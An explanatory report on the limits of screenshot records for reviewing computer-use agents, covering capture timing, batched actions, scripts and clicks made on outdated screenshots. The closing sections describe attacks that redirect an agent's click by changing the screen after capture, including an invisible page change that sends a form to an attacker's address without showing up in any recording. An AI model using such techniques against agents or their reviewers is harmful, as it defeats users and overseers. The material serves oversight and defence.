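# What screenshots of computer-use agent sessions fail to capture

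## How a computer-use agent works and what a screenshot records

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface, clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. It receives a screenshot and returns the next input. Developers use such agents to fill in forms, test websites and collect information from pages that can't be accessed any other way. Whoever runs the agent often keeps the screenshots, in order, after the task ends. This sequence, called the screenshot record, is the obvious place to look when someone later wants to know what the agent did.

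The software takes screenshots so that the agent can choose its next action, and this purpose determines when it takes them and how much of the screen's detail they keep.

### One cycle of the loop

The model never touches the computer directly. Between the two sits a program, the harness, which captures the screen, sends the image to the model and carries out whatever comes back. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's guide for developers, includes a small example of an agent that has to search for pictures of cats. One cycle of it runs roughly like this:

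1. **Capture.** The harness takes an image of the whole display. Anthropic's interface rejects images above a size limit, so on a larger screen the harness shrinks the picture first. The guide's sample code would turn a display of 1512 by 982 pixels into an image of about 1330 by 864.
2. **Reasoning.** The model receives the image along with the user's instruction and works out what to do. The screen does not freeze in the meantime.
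3. **Input.** The model returns three requests at once: click at a certain point near the top of the screen, type "pictures of cats", take a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and turns each of the first two into real mouse or keyboard input.
4. **Wait.** Programs need a moment to react. Anthropic's sample code pauses for half a second after a click, while Google's waits for the page to load and then for one more second.
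5. **Next capture.** The new picture goes back to the model and the cycle repeats, until the model replies with text and asks for no further action.

In this example, one screenshot covers both the click and the typing. No image shows the search box after the click and before the text was entered, because the agent only needed to see the final state. OpenAI goes further with its GPT-6 Astra model, recommending that the model write short scripts to operate the interface, with a screenshot after each small group of actions. When a model requests several actions together, Google's sample code takes one screenshot at the end and attaches a copy to the result of every action. This could mislead a reader of the record, since three actions would come with three images of the same moment.

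Computer-use agents generally take screenshots only after actions. Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use* (2026), trace this to a common assumption in the field that the environment doesn't change between actions. Real desktops do change between actions, and they give the example of an email arriving during a task. The capture interval, the time between two successive screenshots, includes at least the model's reasoning, the input and the wait, and the machine's state can change at any point during it.

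The developer decides what to keep from a session. According to Anthropic, the screenshots, mouse actions, keyboard inputs and files all stay in the developer's own environment. The company recommends logging all actions for troubleshooting, but this requires separate code. Some screenshots may also be dropped during the session. Each one takes up roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens, the units of a model's input, and for its older models Anthropic suggests keeping the last three and dropping the rest every 25 turns, though it advises against this for its newest models. If a developer saves only the conversation as it stands at the end of such a session, most of the early screenshots will be missing.

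### Who reads the images

The agent is the first to read the screenshots, and unlike later readers, it can take another. It can wait if a page is still loading, or scroll if a list runs past the bottom of the window. Anthropic also offers a zoom action, which captures one region of the display at full resolution, for text that is illegible in the shrunken screenshot. Anthropic's examples include file names in a sidebar, tab titles and the status bar.

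A screenshot judge is a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) that decides from screenshots whether an agent succeeded or behaved safely. Developers use judges to score test runs and to supply the reward signal in training. In one recent design, *VeriCUA: Learning Proactive Verification for Reliable GUI Agent Rewards* (2026), the judge writes a set of checks for the task and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved based on evidence from the run. If checks remain unresolved, a second component can operate the live machine to find out more, which is impossible once the machine is gone. An unrelated paper, *VeriCUA: Verification as Agentic Exploration for Computer-Using Agents* (2026), treats recorded sessions as a separate case, in which the verifier has only the recorded frames and logs.

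Human reviewers are usually in this second position too. Anthropic tells developers to carefully review and verify the agent's actions and logs, but a reviewer who does so a week later cannot scroll a page that closed when the session ended.

### Browsers, servers and the structure behind the picture

These agents do much of their work on websites. The browser runs on the agent's machine and displays the page, while a server, usually elsewhere, stores the account, order or message. When the agent clicks "Save", the browser sends a request, the server stores or rejects the change, and the browser updates the page. In this report, "committed state" means what a file or server actually holds, regardless of what the screen shows.

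The distinction also matters on a single computer. In one of OpenAI's practice exercises, a program types a short note into a text editor, saves it and takes a screenshot of the desktop with the note visible. The program then opens the saved file and checks that its contents match the note before reporting success. This check is necessary because the screenshot shows the note in the editor but can't confirm that it was saved to disk.

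A browser represents a page as a tree of elements, such as headings, buttons and text fields, called the Document Object Model (DOM). The browser draws the page from this tree, which can also hold things that the browser does not draw. In another of OpenAI's examples, a fictional parcel page displays the line "Show pickup details", and the locker number and pickup code appear when the agent clicks on it. The number and code are in the DOM from the start, so a program that read the DOM before the click would find them, but a screenshot taken then would not show them.

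The accessibility tree is a related structure that programs provide to describe their interface to screen readers, which read it aloud to blind users. It lists a button as a button, with its label and often its condition, such as "disabled". Some agents work from these trees, with or without screenshots. Sager and colleagues note that web and Android structures tend to be consistent, while the Windows equivalent is often incomplete because many programs are old or built with different toolkits. They give this unevenness as one reason to build agents that rely on vision. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that screenshots record the machine's state more fully.

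The viewport is the part of a page that the window displays. Google's sample code sets it to 1440 by 900 pixels. The part of a long page below the viewport is in the DOM but not in an ordinary screenshot. Some agents in the survey by Sager and colleagues avoid this by rendering an entire application as one image, including the parts a person would have to scroll to see.

### Different states, same picture

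Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026), in *Desktop-Delta Bench*, a test of how well models understand changes on a desktop, give a compact way to describe all this. They write the state of a desktop at time $t$ as

$$s_t = (v_t, h_t, p_t, r_t, c_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the visible interface. Hidden application state, $h_t$, covers what a program holds without displaying it, such as keyboard focus, the clipboard or unsaved changes. The persistent part, $p_t$, consists of files, saved documents and attachments; for web tasks, it makes sense to include the server's records. The process part, $r_t$, records whether programs are running or have hung. Task context, $c_t$, contains the user's request, along with later corrections and safety constraints.

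A screenshot is then a rendering of the state, $o_t = R(s_t)$, and the trouble is that $R$ can turn different states into the same image, or nearly the same one. Take a letter in a word processor, just before and just after the agent saves it:

| Part of the state | Edited, not yet saved | Saved |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | New text on the page, perhaps a small mark in the title bar | New text on the page, no mark |
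| Hidden | Unsaved changes in memory | No unsaved changes |
| Persistent | The file holds the old text | The file holds the new text |
| Process | Word processor running | Word processor running |
| Task context | "Update the letter and save it" | "Update the letter and save it" |

Two of the five rows differ in a way that matters to the user, but as Pillai and colleagues point out, their screenshots may differ by only a single character. Small text in a title bar is also easily lost when the screenshot is shrunk. A better judge might notice a missing asterisk, but if the program draws no mark at all, the two images are identical and no judge can tell them apart.

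Different inputs can also produce the same visible change, so screenshots from before and after don't always show what the agent did in between. Pillai and colleagues removed such pairs from their benchmark, which makes sense for a test with one right answer per question, but someone reviewing a real session can't discard them. The researchers' model also includes visible changes that don't matter to the task, such as a blinking cursor.

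Task context differs from the other four because most of it never appeared on the computer's screen. A screenshot of a sent email looks the same whether the user asked the agent to send it or told the agent to leave it as a draft.

### Four premises about every consequential step

A screenshot record should be judged by whether it captures consequential steps, meaning actions or effects that change data, money, permissions or communication in a way the user would want to know about. Examples include paying an invoice and changing who can open a shared folder. An earlier version of OpenAI's guide, *Computer use*, lists financial transactions and changes to sharing settings among the actions an agent should ask the user about immediately beforehand, even if the user has approved the overall task.

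The definition depends on what a particular user would want to know, so it will always have borderline cases, such as accepting cookies on a website. An October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Computer use tool* lists this with financial transactions and terms of service as something a human should confirm, because it requires affirmative consent. Many users dismiss cookie banners without reading them and would be surprised to find one in a report of what their agent did. But the click grants a permission, and some of the same users might care about that on a medical or political site.

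A step can also be consequential without looking like a decision. For example, OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmitting it, even if nobody presses "Submit".

Someone who holds that screenshots suffice for review is committed, usually without spelling it out, to four premises about every consequential step:

1. It is on the screen at a moment of capture.
2. It is rendered at all.
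3. It lies inside the picture.
4. What the screen displays about it is true.

A screenshot shouldn't have to show the step itself, because a reviewer can infer the deletion from a later screenshot that shows the folder without the file. So "it" should mean the step or some visible sign of it. The first premise should also be read as a claim about timing only, because otherwise it would include the second. With these changes, the argument is valid. If all four premises hold for every consequential step, the record contains a true sign of each step, though a reader may not notice it.

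Each premise can fail while the others hold. Suppose a notice in the middle of the screen correctly says that a folder is now public, but fades before the next screenshot. The notice was visible and accurate, but the screenshot came too late to record it. An agent might also delete a file with a typed command that runs outside any window. This is an ordinary situation, since Anthropic notes that its models typically use a command-line tool and a text-editing tool alongside the mouse and keyboard. The file stays deleted, but if no window ever lists the folder, no later screenshot will show that the file is gone.

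The third premise fails when an email has one recipient too many and the extra address sits just below the edge of the window. The program has laid out the address correctly, and it stays there for minutes, but the screenshot doesn't include it. The fourth premise fails when a page displays "Saved" at the moment of capture although the server has rejected the change. That screenshot is sharp, complete and well timed, but the message it shows is false.

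These failures are separate, so fixing one may not fix the others. Recording video instead of stills would catch the fading notice, but not the command, the address below the edge or the refused change. For Desktop-Delta Bench, Pillai and colleagues captured the screen ten times a second, far more often than an agent's loop does. They still logged the mouse and keyboard separately, and took the correct answers for their test from that log.

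## Events and actions between two screenshots

Screenshots can miss important events and actions. Something may appear on the screen and disappear before the next screenshot, or the agent may carry out several actions between one screenshot and the next.

### The chance of catching a brief event

A screenshot record is a set of samples. Suppose the harness takes a screenshot every $T$ seconds, and a notice appears at a random moment and stays up for $d$ seconds. The notice ends up in the record if the next capture comes within $d$ seconds of its appearance. When $d$ is shorter than $T$, this happens only if the notice appears during the last $d$ seconds of the interval, so

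$$P(\text{seen}) = \min\left(1, \frac{d}{T}\right)$$

If screenshots are 4 seconds apart, a notice that appears at a random moment and stays up for 2 seconds has a one-half chance of being captured. A notice that appears 1 second after a screenshot is gone at 3 seconds, so the next screenshot, at 4 seconds, does not show it. One that appears at 2.5 seconds is still visible at 4. If a session produces five such notices at unrelated moments, the chance that the screenshots show all five is $(1/2)^5$, or about 3%.

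Real capture intervals vary, because the model takes longer over some steps than others, and working with their average can make the record look better than it is. For intervals $T_1, T_2, \ldots$ the chance becomes

$$P(\text{seen}) = \frac{\sum_i \min(T_i, d)}{\sum_i T_i}$$

If the intervals between screenshots alternate between 2 and 6 seconds, the average is 4 seconds, so the simple formula gives a 4-second notice a probability of 1 of appearing in a screenshot. The true probability is $(2+4)/(2+6)$, or 75%, because a notice that starts in the first 2 seconds of a 6-second interval disappears before the next screenshot.

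### Notices that the agent's own action sets off

The formulas suit events whose timing doesn't depend on the agent, such as an incoming email. But many transient events (things that appear on screen and disappear by themselves) that a reviewer would care about are responses to the agent's input, like "Message sent" or "Anyone with the link can now view". The program times the notice from the click, and the harness times its screenshot from the same click, so the screenshot's timing relative to the notice isn't random.

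Suppose a session runs like this:

| Time after the click | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | Screenshot |
| 1.4 s | Notice appears |
| 4.4 s | Notice disappears |
| 6.0 s | Screenshot |

The chance of capturing this notice is zero, although the formula for random events gives 60% for a 3-second notice and a 5-second interval. If the agent repeats the action ten times with the same timing, the notice will be missing from the record all ten times. If another program displayed its notice from the 0.5-second mark to the 3.5-second mark, every screenshot taken at the 1-second mark would include it. In practice, server and model response times vary, which makes the pattern slightly less regular, but it's still a mistake to assume that enough repetitions will eventually capture the notice.

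What a screenshot shows depends heavily on how long the harness waits after an action before taking it, and there is no agreed value. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found waits ranging from 0 to 10 seconds in the official agent scripts for OSWorld, a widely used set of desktop tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) used 3 seconds in its experiments. That gives most pages time to load, but a notice that appears at once and lasts 2.5 seconds is gone before the screenshot. A shorter wait would catch this notice but also capture more half-drawn pages.

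No single wait between an action and the next screenshot would suit every step. In the OSWorld runs that Su and colleagues timed, the screen took a median of 1.22 seconds to settle after an action, but the slowest 1% took around 16 seconds or more. A confirmation at the end of such a slow operation may appear after the agent has started its next step.

### What agents miss with one screenshot per step

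The most direct measurements of this gap concern what agents miss while working, rather than what reviewers miss afterwards. Li and Shi (2026), in *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use*, put the typical capture interval at 3 to 5 seconds. They list four kinds of content that the usual loop misses:

- transient events, such as notices and dialogs that close by themselves
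- continuous visual media, such as videos, animated tutorials and changing slides
- audio, such as speech in a meeting
- periodic noise, such as loading spinners and blinking cursors

The last of these is hardly a loss, since Li and Shi want the agent to ignore it. It is on the list because it confuses software that looks for differences between frames. Giving the model more of its old screenshots doesn't help with the other three, because those screenshots were also taken after actions.

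Screenshots can be especially hard to interpret without the session's audio. In one task, a speaker in a simulated meeting says that the launch date has moved to April 28, and the agent has to enter the new date. An agent given only screenshots waited through all 15 steps it was allowed. Another, which also received a transcript of the speech, entered the date on its second step. Screenshots of the successful run would show the right date in the field next to a slide about the project team, but not where the date came from.

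This task belongs to DynaCU-Bench, a benchmark of 100 browser tasks that Li and Shi designed to be unsolvable from static screenshots. It has ten families of ten tasks each: podcasts, meetings, screen recordings, carousels, live dashboards, transient notices, phone calls, interviews, shared documents and games. One task asks the agent to accept a cookie banner before it disappears. Another asks how many of the five reviews in a rotating carousel contain the word "excellent", though a screenshot can show at most one review. A program scores 93 of the tasks by checking the state of the page. A language model scores one of the others and helps score the remaining six.

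Li and Shi ran each model in the standard loop and again with their Agent-Computer Observation Interface (AOI), a software layer that keeps observing between actions. AOI samples the screen about three times a second and keeps a frame if at least 1% of the pixels have changed since the last one it kept, up to five frames per step. It also transcribes speech and has the model write a short description of whatever is new on the screen. These descriptions stay in the model's context after the harness drops the images.

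| Model | All 100 tasks, standard | All 100 tasks, AOI | 10 notice tasks, standard | 10 notice tasks, AOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 82 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 57 | 2 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 69 | 0 | 9 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 55 | 0 | 5 |
| Fara-7B | 17 | 34 | 4 | 3 |

Every model tested gained 17 to 48 percentage points except Gemini 3 Flash, whose 9-point gain could be due to chance. On the transient notices, the five models in the table together went from 10 successes in 50 attempts to 34.

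These numbers may be unreliable because each model attempted only ten notice tasks, once per setting. In a variant where Claude wrote its descriptions but the software then deleted them, its score on the same tasks fell from 9 to 4, a drop as large as its entire gain on notices. Li and Shi attribute this drop to random variation.

AOI also uses a new prompt, which includes a list of the page's elements, taken from the DOM, and a structured history of earlier steps. When Li and Shi gave Claude this prompt without any extra frames or sound, its total rose from 38 to 57. So 19 of the 44 points came from the prompt, not from observing events between screenshots.

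### Frames, descriptions and a model that did worse

Li and Shi thought the software's choice of frames might matter. They tried five methods with Claude: one frame per second, three per second, random frames, frames with enough changed pixels, and a filter that compares the meaning of images. All five scored between 56 and 58 out of 100. With the prompt held fixed, the extra images added only 1 point, but they added 10 when the model also described them in words.

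The descriptions had the largest effect of any single component, raising Claude's score from 64 to 82. In the variant that deleted them after each step, the score was 74. Li and Shi attribute about 10 of the 18 points to the model putting what it saw into words, though this part could be chance, and the other 8 to having the text available later.

The choice of frames still matters for a record. The benchmark measures whether the agent finishes its task, and many different frames may be good enough for that. But a reviewer who wants to know whether a folder became public needs a frame that includes that notice. AOI's 1% threshold could easily exclude that frame. On a 1280 by 720 display, 1% is about 9,200 pixels, and the word "Saved" appearing in a toolbar changes far fewer.

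The written descriptions are more useful to a reviewer than the benchmark scores suggest, because they are still available when the images aren't. But they are the model's own account of the screen, and Li and Shi point out that any number the model misreads stays wrong in the history.

Gemini 3 Flash solved 57 tasks with the new prompt, the transcripts and the descriptions, but only 45 when AOI also sent it the extra frames. Li and Shi then replaced the frames with random noise of the same size on 50 visual tasks. The model solved 17 of them, compared with 18 with real frames and 24 with none. This suggests that adding images hurt performance regardless of what they showed, although the differences are small enough to be chance. The results are still a reason not to send every frame to the model, though the harness can save the frames to disk.

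### Letting the screen trigger the screenshot

Su and colleagues object that AOI is passive because the agent sees the frames collected between steps only at its next scheduled observation. Their alternative, NightWatch, uses changes on the screen to time the next screenshot. A model with 0.8 billion parameters monitors the screen at ten frames per second. When enough pixels change, the model estimates answers to questions from a fixed list of 16, such as whether a new dialog has appeared or whether something is still loading.

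The harness intervenes in three ways when these estimates cross fixed thresholds. If a dialog, an error or a new page appears while the agent is reasoning, the harness cancels the reasoning and restarts it from a fresh screenshot. If the target of a pending click has changed, the harness discards the click. The section *Clicks made on an outdated screenshot* covers this problem. After an action, the harness takes the next screenshot as soon as the screen seems to have settled, instead of waiting a set time.

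In one example, a DynaCU-Bench page displays a series of error notices and asks for the third error code. The agent took a screenshot at 6.5 seconds, when only two codes had appeared. The next notice appeared at 7.9 seconds, while the agent was still reasoning. NightWatch interrupted the agent, and a new screenshot at 8.4 seconds included the third code. The agent solved this task in all three runs with NightWatch and in two of three without it.

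Su and colleagues tested the system on 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, running each three times. With MiMo-V2.6-Flash, the larger of their two agent models, the success rate was 68.0%, compared with 66.3% for the standard loop, a difference well within the variation between runs. But the time spent outside the model's reasoning fell by a third, from 197 to 133 seconds per task. The share of steps in which the agent worked from a screenshot of a moving screen also fell, from 9.6% to 2.6%. This improves the record too, because fewer of its screenshots show a page halfway through a change.

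On the 49 DynaCU-Bench tasks that don't need sound, the same model's success rate rose from 39.5% to 44.2%. The smaller model's rate, for Qwen3.8-27B, stayed at 34.7%.

NightWatch did not improve results on transient notices. The larger model solved 33.3% of those attempts with NightWatch and 36.7% in the standard loop, and six of the ten tasks failed in every run of both. A fresh screenshot doesn't help much if the notice disappears before the agent can respond. On the tasks that neither method ever solved, the model spent about 9 seconds reasoning per step.

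AOI also scored 36.7% on notices in these tests, no better than the standard loop, whereas Li and Shi had reported large gains. Su and colleagues used a different model and removed AOI's list of page elements so that all methods would work from screenshots alone. They also report that AOI's software kept few frames on these pages, about one for every three steps. It's hard to tell which of these explains the difference, but the result makes it less likely that the extra frames alone produced the earlier gains.

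NightWatch can still miss an ordinary notice, which can trigger a screenshot during the wait after an action but doesn't interrupt the agent's reasoning. In the example with captures at 1 and 6 seconds, the agent would already be reasoning when the notice appeared at 1.4 seconds, so NightWatch would probably not have taken a screenshot of it. The notice would be visible in the monitor's own frames, if the developer kept them.

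### Several actions before one screenshot

Screenshots also miss intermediate screens when the agent acts more often than the harness captures. Suppose the agent ticks "Share with everyone", clicks "Save" and closes the settings dialog in a single request. The next screenshot shows the page behind the dialog. The earlier screens may each have stayed up long enough to capture, but the harness was set to take a screenshot only after the last action.

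OpenAI's computer tool also allows such batches. How often an agent batches its actions depends on the model and the settings. In *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 always batched its actions, while the Claude models did so only when the researchers switched on a batch tool. Two equally careful records of the same task can therefore differ a lot in detail.

The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) states that batched actions made up about 40% of all actions on two versions of OSWorld, and that the average batch contained 3.1 elementary actions. A batch of three actions leaves two intermediate screens out of the record.

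Models can learn to batch actions, putting several in one call, without being told to. The training setup in *CUA-Gym* (2026) allowed batching but never required it, and the model began doing it during reinforcement learning. The agent instructions in *Hybrid Computer Use* (2026), by contrast, direct the model to put all the actions it can work out from one screenshot into a single call.

For actions that go through the accessibility tree, the *Hybrid Computer Use* tool also returns a short text listing what changed, such as a checkbox going from unticked to ticked or a dialog opening. This text describes the step better than many screenshots would, but a developer who saves only the images loses it.

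### Scripts in place of clicks

Code execution, the script-writing method that OpenAI recommends for GPT-6 Astra, can fit even more actions between two screenshots because one script can contain loops and conditions. An agent might write a script that archives every email older than a year, and the final screenshot would show only the messages that remain. If the developer kept the script, a reviewer could read the rule but couldn't tell from it alone how many messages matched or which ones.

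In OpenAI's example, the script also controls which screenshots the model receives, because it must explicitly return each one. The advice to take a screenshot after each small group of actions is sensible, but the example code doesn't enforce it.

Scripts also tend to shorten sessions. The survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) describes CoAct-1, a system that can give part of a task to a second agent that writes code. CoAct-1 took 10.15 steps on average, while two agents that worked through the graphical interface took 14.90 and 15.22. With one screenshot per step, its record would be about a third shorter than theirs. These are different systems, so code may not account for the whole difference.

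Agents can use scripts in place of interface input even when they have ordinary mouse and keyboard tools. In *RecreationWorld* (Bai, Deng and colleagues, 2026), agents had to rebuild existing applications by exploring a running copy and then writing their own version. Claude Opus 5 wrote a shell script to explore the menus of one application, the document editor TeXworks. The script pressed the right arrow key, waited half a second and saved a screenshot, eight times in a row. Later the agent wrote a similar script and ran it on both the original and its own version.

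A log of tool calls would list each of these scripts as a single shell command. The older Claude Opus 4.8 had opened the same menus with separate calls to the desktop tools. Bai and colleagues conclude that counting calls to the dedicated interface tools misses part of an agent's work in the interface.

In this case, the pictures existed in a temporary folder on the agent's machine. A harness that saves only its own screenshots would not save them, and they would be lost when the developer deleted the machine.

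Across 249 pairs of sessions, the average number of shell commands rose from 61 with Opus 4.8 to 180 with Opus 5, while calls to the interface tools barely changed, from 106 to 108. These averages don't show how much clicking and typing moved into scripts, because the shell count includes tasks like compiling code and editing files, and the two models ran in different software.

Developers have a strong financial reason to do more of this. Bai and colleagues also compared single-action calls with a setup in which Opus 4.8 could write programs to control the interface and choose which observations to look at. Quality was similar on 50 Windows applications. In the 39 pairs of sessions with complete usage data, the estimated model cost fell from $90.50 to $41.58 per task, and the time fell from 4.12 to 3.04 hours. They ran each task only once per setup, but the savings were large and came partly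 from returning fewer observations.

### What a denser recording recovers and what it costs

Recording the screen continuously fixes most of the timing problem. At three frames per second, any change that stays on screen for longer than a third of a second will appear in at least one frame, whether or not the agent caused it. At ten frames per second, the limit is a tenth of a second. The notice shown from 1.4 to 4.4 seconds would appear in about nine frames at the lower rate.

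A ten-minute session with a screenshot every 4 seconds produces 150 images. Three frames per second would produce 1,800, and ten would produce 6,000. Dropping frames in which nothing changed greatly reduces these numbers. In Li and Shi's tests with Claude, on tasks they had chosen because the screen moves, AOI kept 211 extra frames over 481 steps, or 44% more images than the standard loop. On 50 tasks with static pages, it kept 7 extra frames in total. The saving depends on the threshold for how much change counts, and a threshold low enough to catch one changed word will also keep many frames in which only a spinner moved.

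The two studies found opposite effects on cost when the agent receives the extra frames. Li and Shi found that AOI lowered token costs by 15 to 50% because agents finished in fewer steps. Claude went from 10.7 steps per task to 4.8, although each task took slightly longer. On OSWorld, Su and colleagues found that AOI's frames increased the input per model call from about 4,500 to 7,000 tokens and raised the cost per task by 52% for one model and 37% for the other. Costs probably rose because most OSWorld tasks can be done from static screenshots, so the extra images saved few steps.

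A recording made only for later review avoids this problem because its frames never go to the model. It still requires storage and some processing, and it risks keeping more of any private material that appears on screen. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for many developers, particularly if the agent can send messages or change who has access to files.

More frequent screenshots recover more of a batch or a script when its actions run slowly. The TeXworks script waited half a second between key presses, so three frames per second would have been enough to capture all eight menus. Without those pauses, a script can open and close a menu within a tenth of a second, and the menu may never appear in a frame. Even when the frames capture every change, an action log is needed to show which input produced each one.

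## Clicks made on an outdated screenshot

The screen may change between a screenshot and the click that follows it. A reviewer who looks up the click's logged coordinates in that screenshot may therefore identify the wrong element.

The observation-to-action gap is the time between the screenshot an agent reasons from and the input it then sends. If the harness captures the screen at $T_{obs}$ and sends the click at $T_{act}$, the gap is

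$$\Delta = T_{act} - T_{obs}$$

Most of the delay between the screenshot and the click is usually the model's reasoning time. Many agents specify a click only as a pair of coordinates, so it lands on whatever is at that point when it arrives.

Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The name comes from programs that check whether they are allowed to open a file, then open it by name a moment later, when the name may lead to a different file. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) described the same pattern in computer-use agents, with the screenshot as the check and the click as the use.

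### Outdated screenshots and poor aim

Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, gives a precise definition. Say the agent wants to click element $e^*$ and chooses the point $c$. The fault has two conditions:

1. At $T_{obs}$, the point $c$ lies inside $e^*$.
2. At $T_{act}$, a different element occupies $c$.

Xu also requires an attacker to control the second element, because the paper is about security. Without that requirement, the definition covers accidents too.

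A click can also go wrong because of poor aim, as when an agent trying to click "Save" picks a point on "Cancel". That click would miss however quickly it arrived. A reviewer can often distinguish poor aim from an outdated screenshot by marking the click on the earlier screenshot, after allowing for any shrinking by the harness. The agent aimed badly if the mark is outside "Save", but if the mark is inside "Save" and "Cancel" received the click, the screen must have changed.

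The two faults also need different remedies. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) treats both as cases where the agent's view of the screen differs from the screen's true state, and proposes checking the image around the chosen point and the agent's stated reasons. This can catch an agent aiming at the wrong button. But as Xu points out, it tests whether the choice was right for the screenshot, so it doesn't address changes that happen after the screenshot is taken.

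### Why the record misleads

When a click lands on the wrong element because the screen changed, the earlier screenshot shows the right button, the logged coordinate falls inside it, and the agent names it in its written reasoning. The coordinate and the reasoning both come from that screenshot, so they add no evidence about what was on the screen a few seconds later, though a reviewer might count all three as evidence that the agent clicked the button. In one of Xu's tests, the agent consistently reported clicking "Place Order" when the click had gone to a different window.

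The next screenshot sometimes makes the error obvious, for example by showing an advertiser's website. In other cases the evidence is easy to overlook. Suppose an inbox lists messages A, B, C and D, newest first, with an archive button on each row. The agent decides to archive C, in the third row. While it is reasoning, a new message N arrives and pushes every row down, so the click archives B. The next screenshot shows N, A, C and D. With one message added and one archived, the total is what a reviewer would expect. They would have to compare the subject lines to notice that the agent archived the wrong message.

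A pop-up that closes when clicked can leave even less evidence. The page looks the same before and after the click, so a reviewer would probably conclude that the click did nothing.

The agent's later explanation can also be wrong. *Mind the Gap* (Qian, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies this fault in agents that operate Android phones. In one log, an agent that was supposed to write a note finds Google Photos open. It concludes that its earlier attempt to open the notes app failed, and returns to the home screen to try again. The notes app had opened, but another app replaced it before the agent's tap arrived. Someone reading the log would wrongly believe that the launch had failed and would not learn that the tap had landed in the wrong app.

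### Ordinary causes

Late-loading content is a common cause of these misplaced clicks on the web. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Forbes homepage, which displays normally and then loads an advertisement over part of the area the agent intends to click. The click opens the advertiser's page. Late-loading content can also move a button without covering it, as when an image finishes loading above a form.

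Pop-ups can also come from outside the page the agent is using. In an example from Qian and colleagues, a phone call comes in just as an agent is about to send a message, and the agent's tap answers the call. On a desktop, a program that has finished a long export might open its results in front of the form the agent is filling in. If that window takes keyboard focus, it will also receive the agent's typing.

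The contents of a list or carousel can change while its outline stays the same. *Interaction Interferences* (Schmid, Malacria and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in people, such as when a list updates just before someone clicks on it. People sometimes notice the change too late to stop the click. An agent working from an earlier screenshot can't notice the change before it clicks.

Sometimes the screenshot is already out of date when the model receives it, because the harness captured the page before it finished rendering. A screenshot can also become outdated during a batch of actions, because the agent chooses every click point from that one screenshot and the first click may move the other targets.

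A harness can also have a newer screenshot and not use it. *One Step, Four Clocks* (Chen and Wang, 2026) calls an action "stale" if newer evidence was available before the decision became final, and "invalidated" if the action was still correct at that point but wrong by the time it arrived. A harness could fix a stale action by using the newer screenshot, but it can make invalidated actions less common only by delivering actions faster.

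### How web developers measure layout shift

Web developers already have a measure for pages that move unexpectedly. For two successive frames, the browser calculates

$$\text{layout shift score} = \text{impact fraction} \times \text{distance fraction}$$

The impact fraction is the share of the viewport that the moving elements cover, counting both their old and new positions. The distance fraction is how far they moved relative to the size of the viewport. In an example from Google's web.dev guide *Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS)*, several items in a list of animals shift down the page. Their old and new positions cover about 60% of the viewport, and the item that moves furthest travels about 30% of the viewport's height, so the score is $0.60 \times 0.3 = 0.18$.

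According to Unlighthouse's *What is Cumulative Layout Shift (CLS)?*, a glossary page for developers, a score of 0.1 or less is good and anything above 0.25 is poor. The example's score falls between these thresholds.

An agent's click can miss its target even when the page has a good layout shift score. Suppose a banner 60 pixels high appears at the top of a viewport 800 pixels high and 400 wide, and pushes everything down. The distance fraction is $60/800 = 0.075$ and the impact fraction can't be more than 1, so the score is at most 0.075. That counts as good, but a button 40 pixels high would no longer be under the point the agent chose.

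The score also leaves out some changes that matter to agents. It measures movement, so a pop-up that covers a button without moving anything doesn't affect it. It excludes shifts within 500 milliseconds of a user's input because the user presumably caused them, but these are the shifts most likely to make the second click in a batch miss its target.

### How long the gap lasts

Xu measured the gap between screenshot and action on an Ubuntu desktop with Claude Opus 4.6, using ten OSWorld tasks that involved files, a terminal and a browser. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds, with a standard deviation of 3.59 and a range of 3.18 to 13.23. Ten tasks are very few for a quantity that varies this much. If they were a random sample, a rough 95% confidence interval for the mean would be 3.9 to 9.1 seconds. The gap can also be longer, as in one of Xu's later trials, where Qwen3.6-plus took 35.2 seconds.

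Qian and colleagues found similar times on Android. They measured five agents on three tasks each, with ten trials per task, and the averages ranged from 4.18 to 15.43 seconds. AutoGLM was fastest, at 4 to 5 seconds, while Mobile-Agent-v3 took 11 to 15. Individual gaps must have varied more widely than these averages. Jiang and colleagues estimated 10 to 15 seconds for the browser agent they tested.

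The differences between these studies could come from the models, the tasks or the network, so they don't show that phones or browsers are slower than desktops. But in all three, the agent typically acts on a screenshot that is several seconds old. Recording more screenshots wouldn't change this unless the harness also used them before sending the click.

### Changes made on purpose

Xu tested how often an attacker could redirect a click by changing the screen between the screenshot and the click. The table shows the results, with 45 trials for each kind of change and model.

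| Change | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | Qwen3.6-plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A window fills the screen | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| A window covers the button | 100% | 57.8% | 0% |
| The web page changes invisibly | 100% | 91.1% | 100% |

Qwen3.6-plus scored 0% because its clicks fell just outside the window, which Xu had positioned where Claude usually clicks. GPT-4o tended to click about 50 pixels lower than Claude and often missed the window too. The results for these two models mainly reflect where they click, and the 0% doesn't mean that Qwen noticed the window or resisted the attack.

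The full-screen results are also hard to interpret because Xu describes the window as appearing after the screenshot, but a summary in the same paper lists it as visible in the screenshot. If the agent could see the window, it wasn't acting on outdated information. The other two tests don't have this problem.

The invisible change is the hardest for a reviewer to detect. The agent clicked what looked like the normal order button, and the browser sent the form to the attacker's address. Screenshots from before and after the change were identical, so even a continuous recording of the screen would not have revealed the problem.

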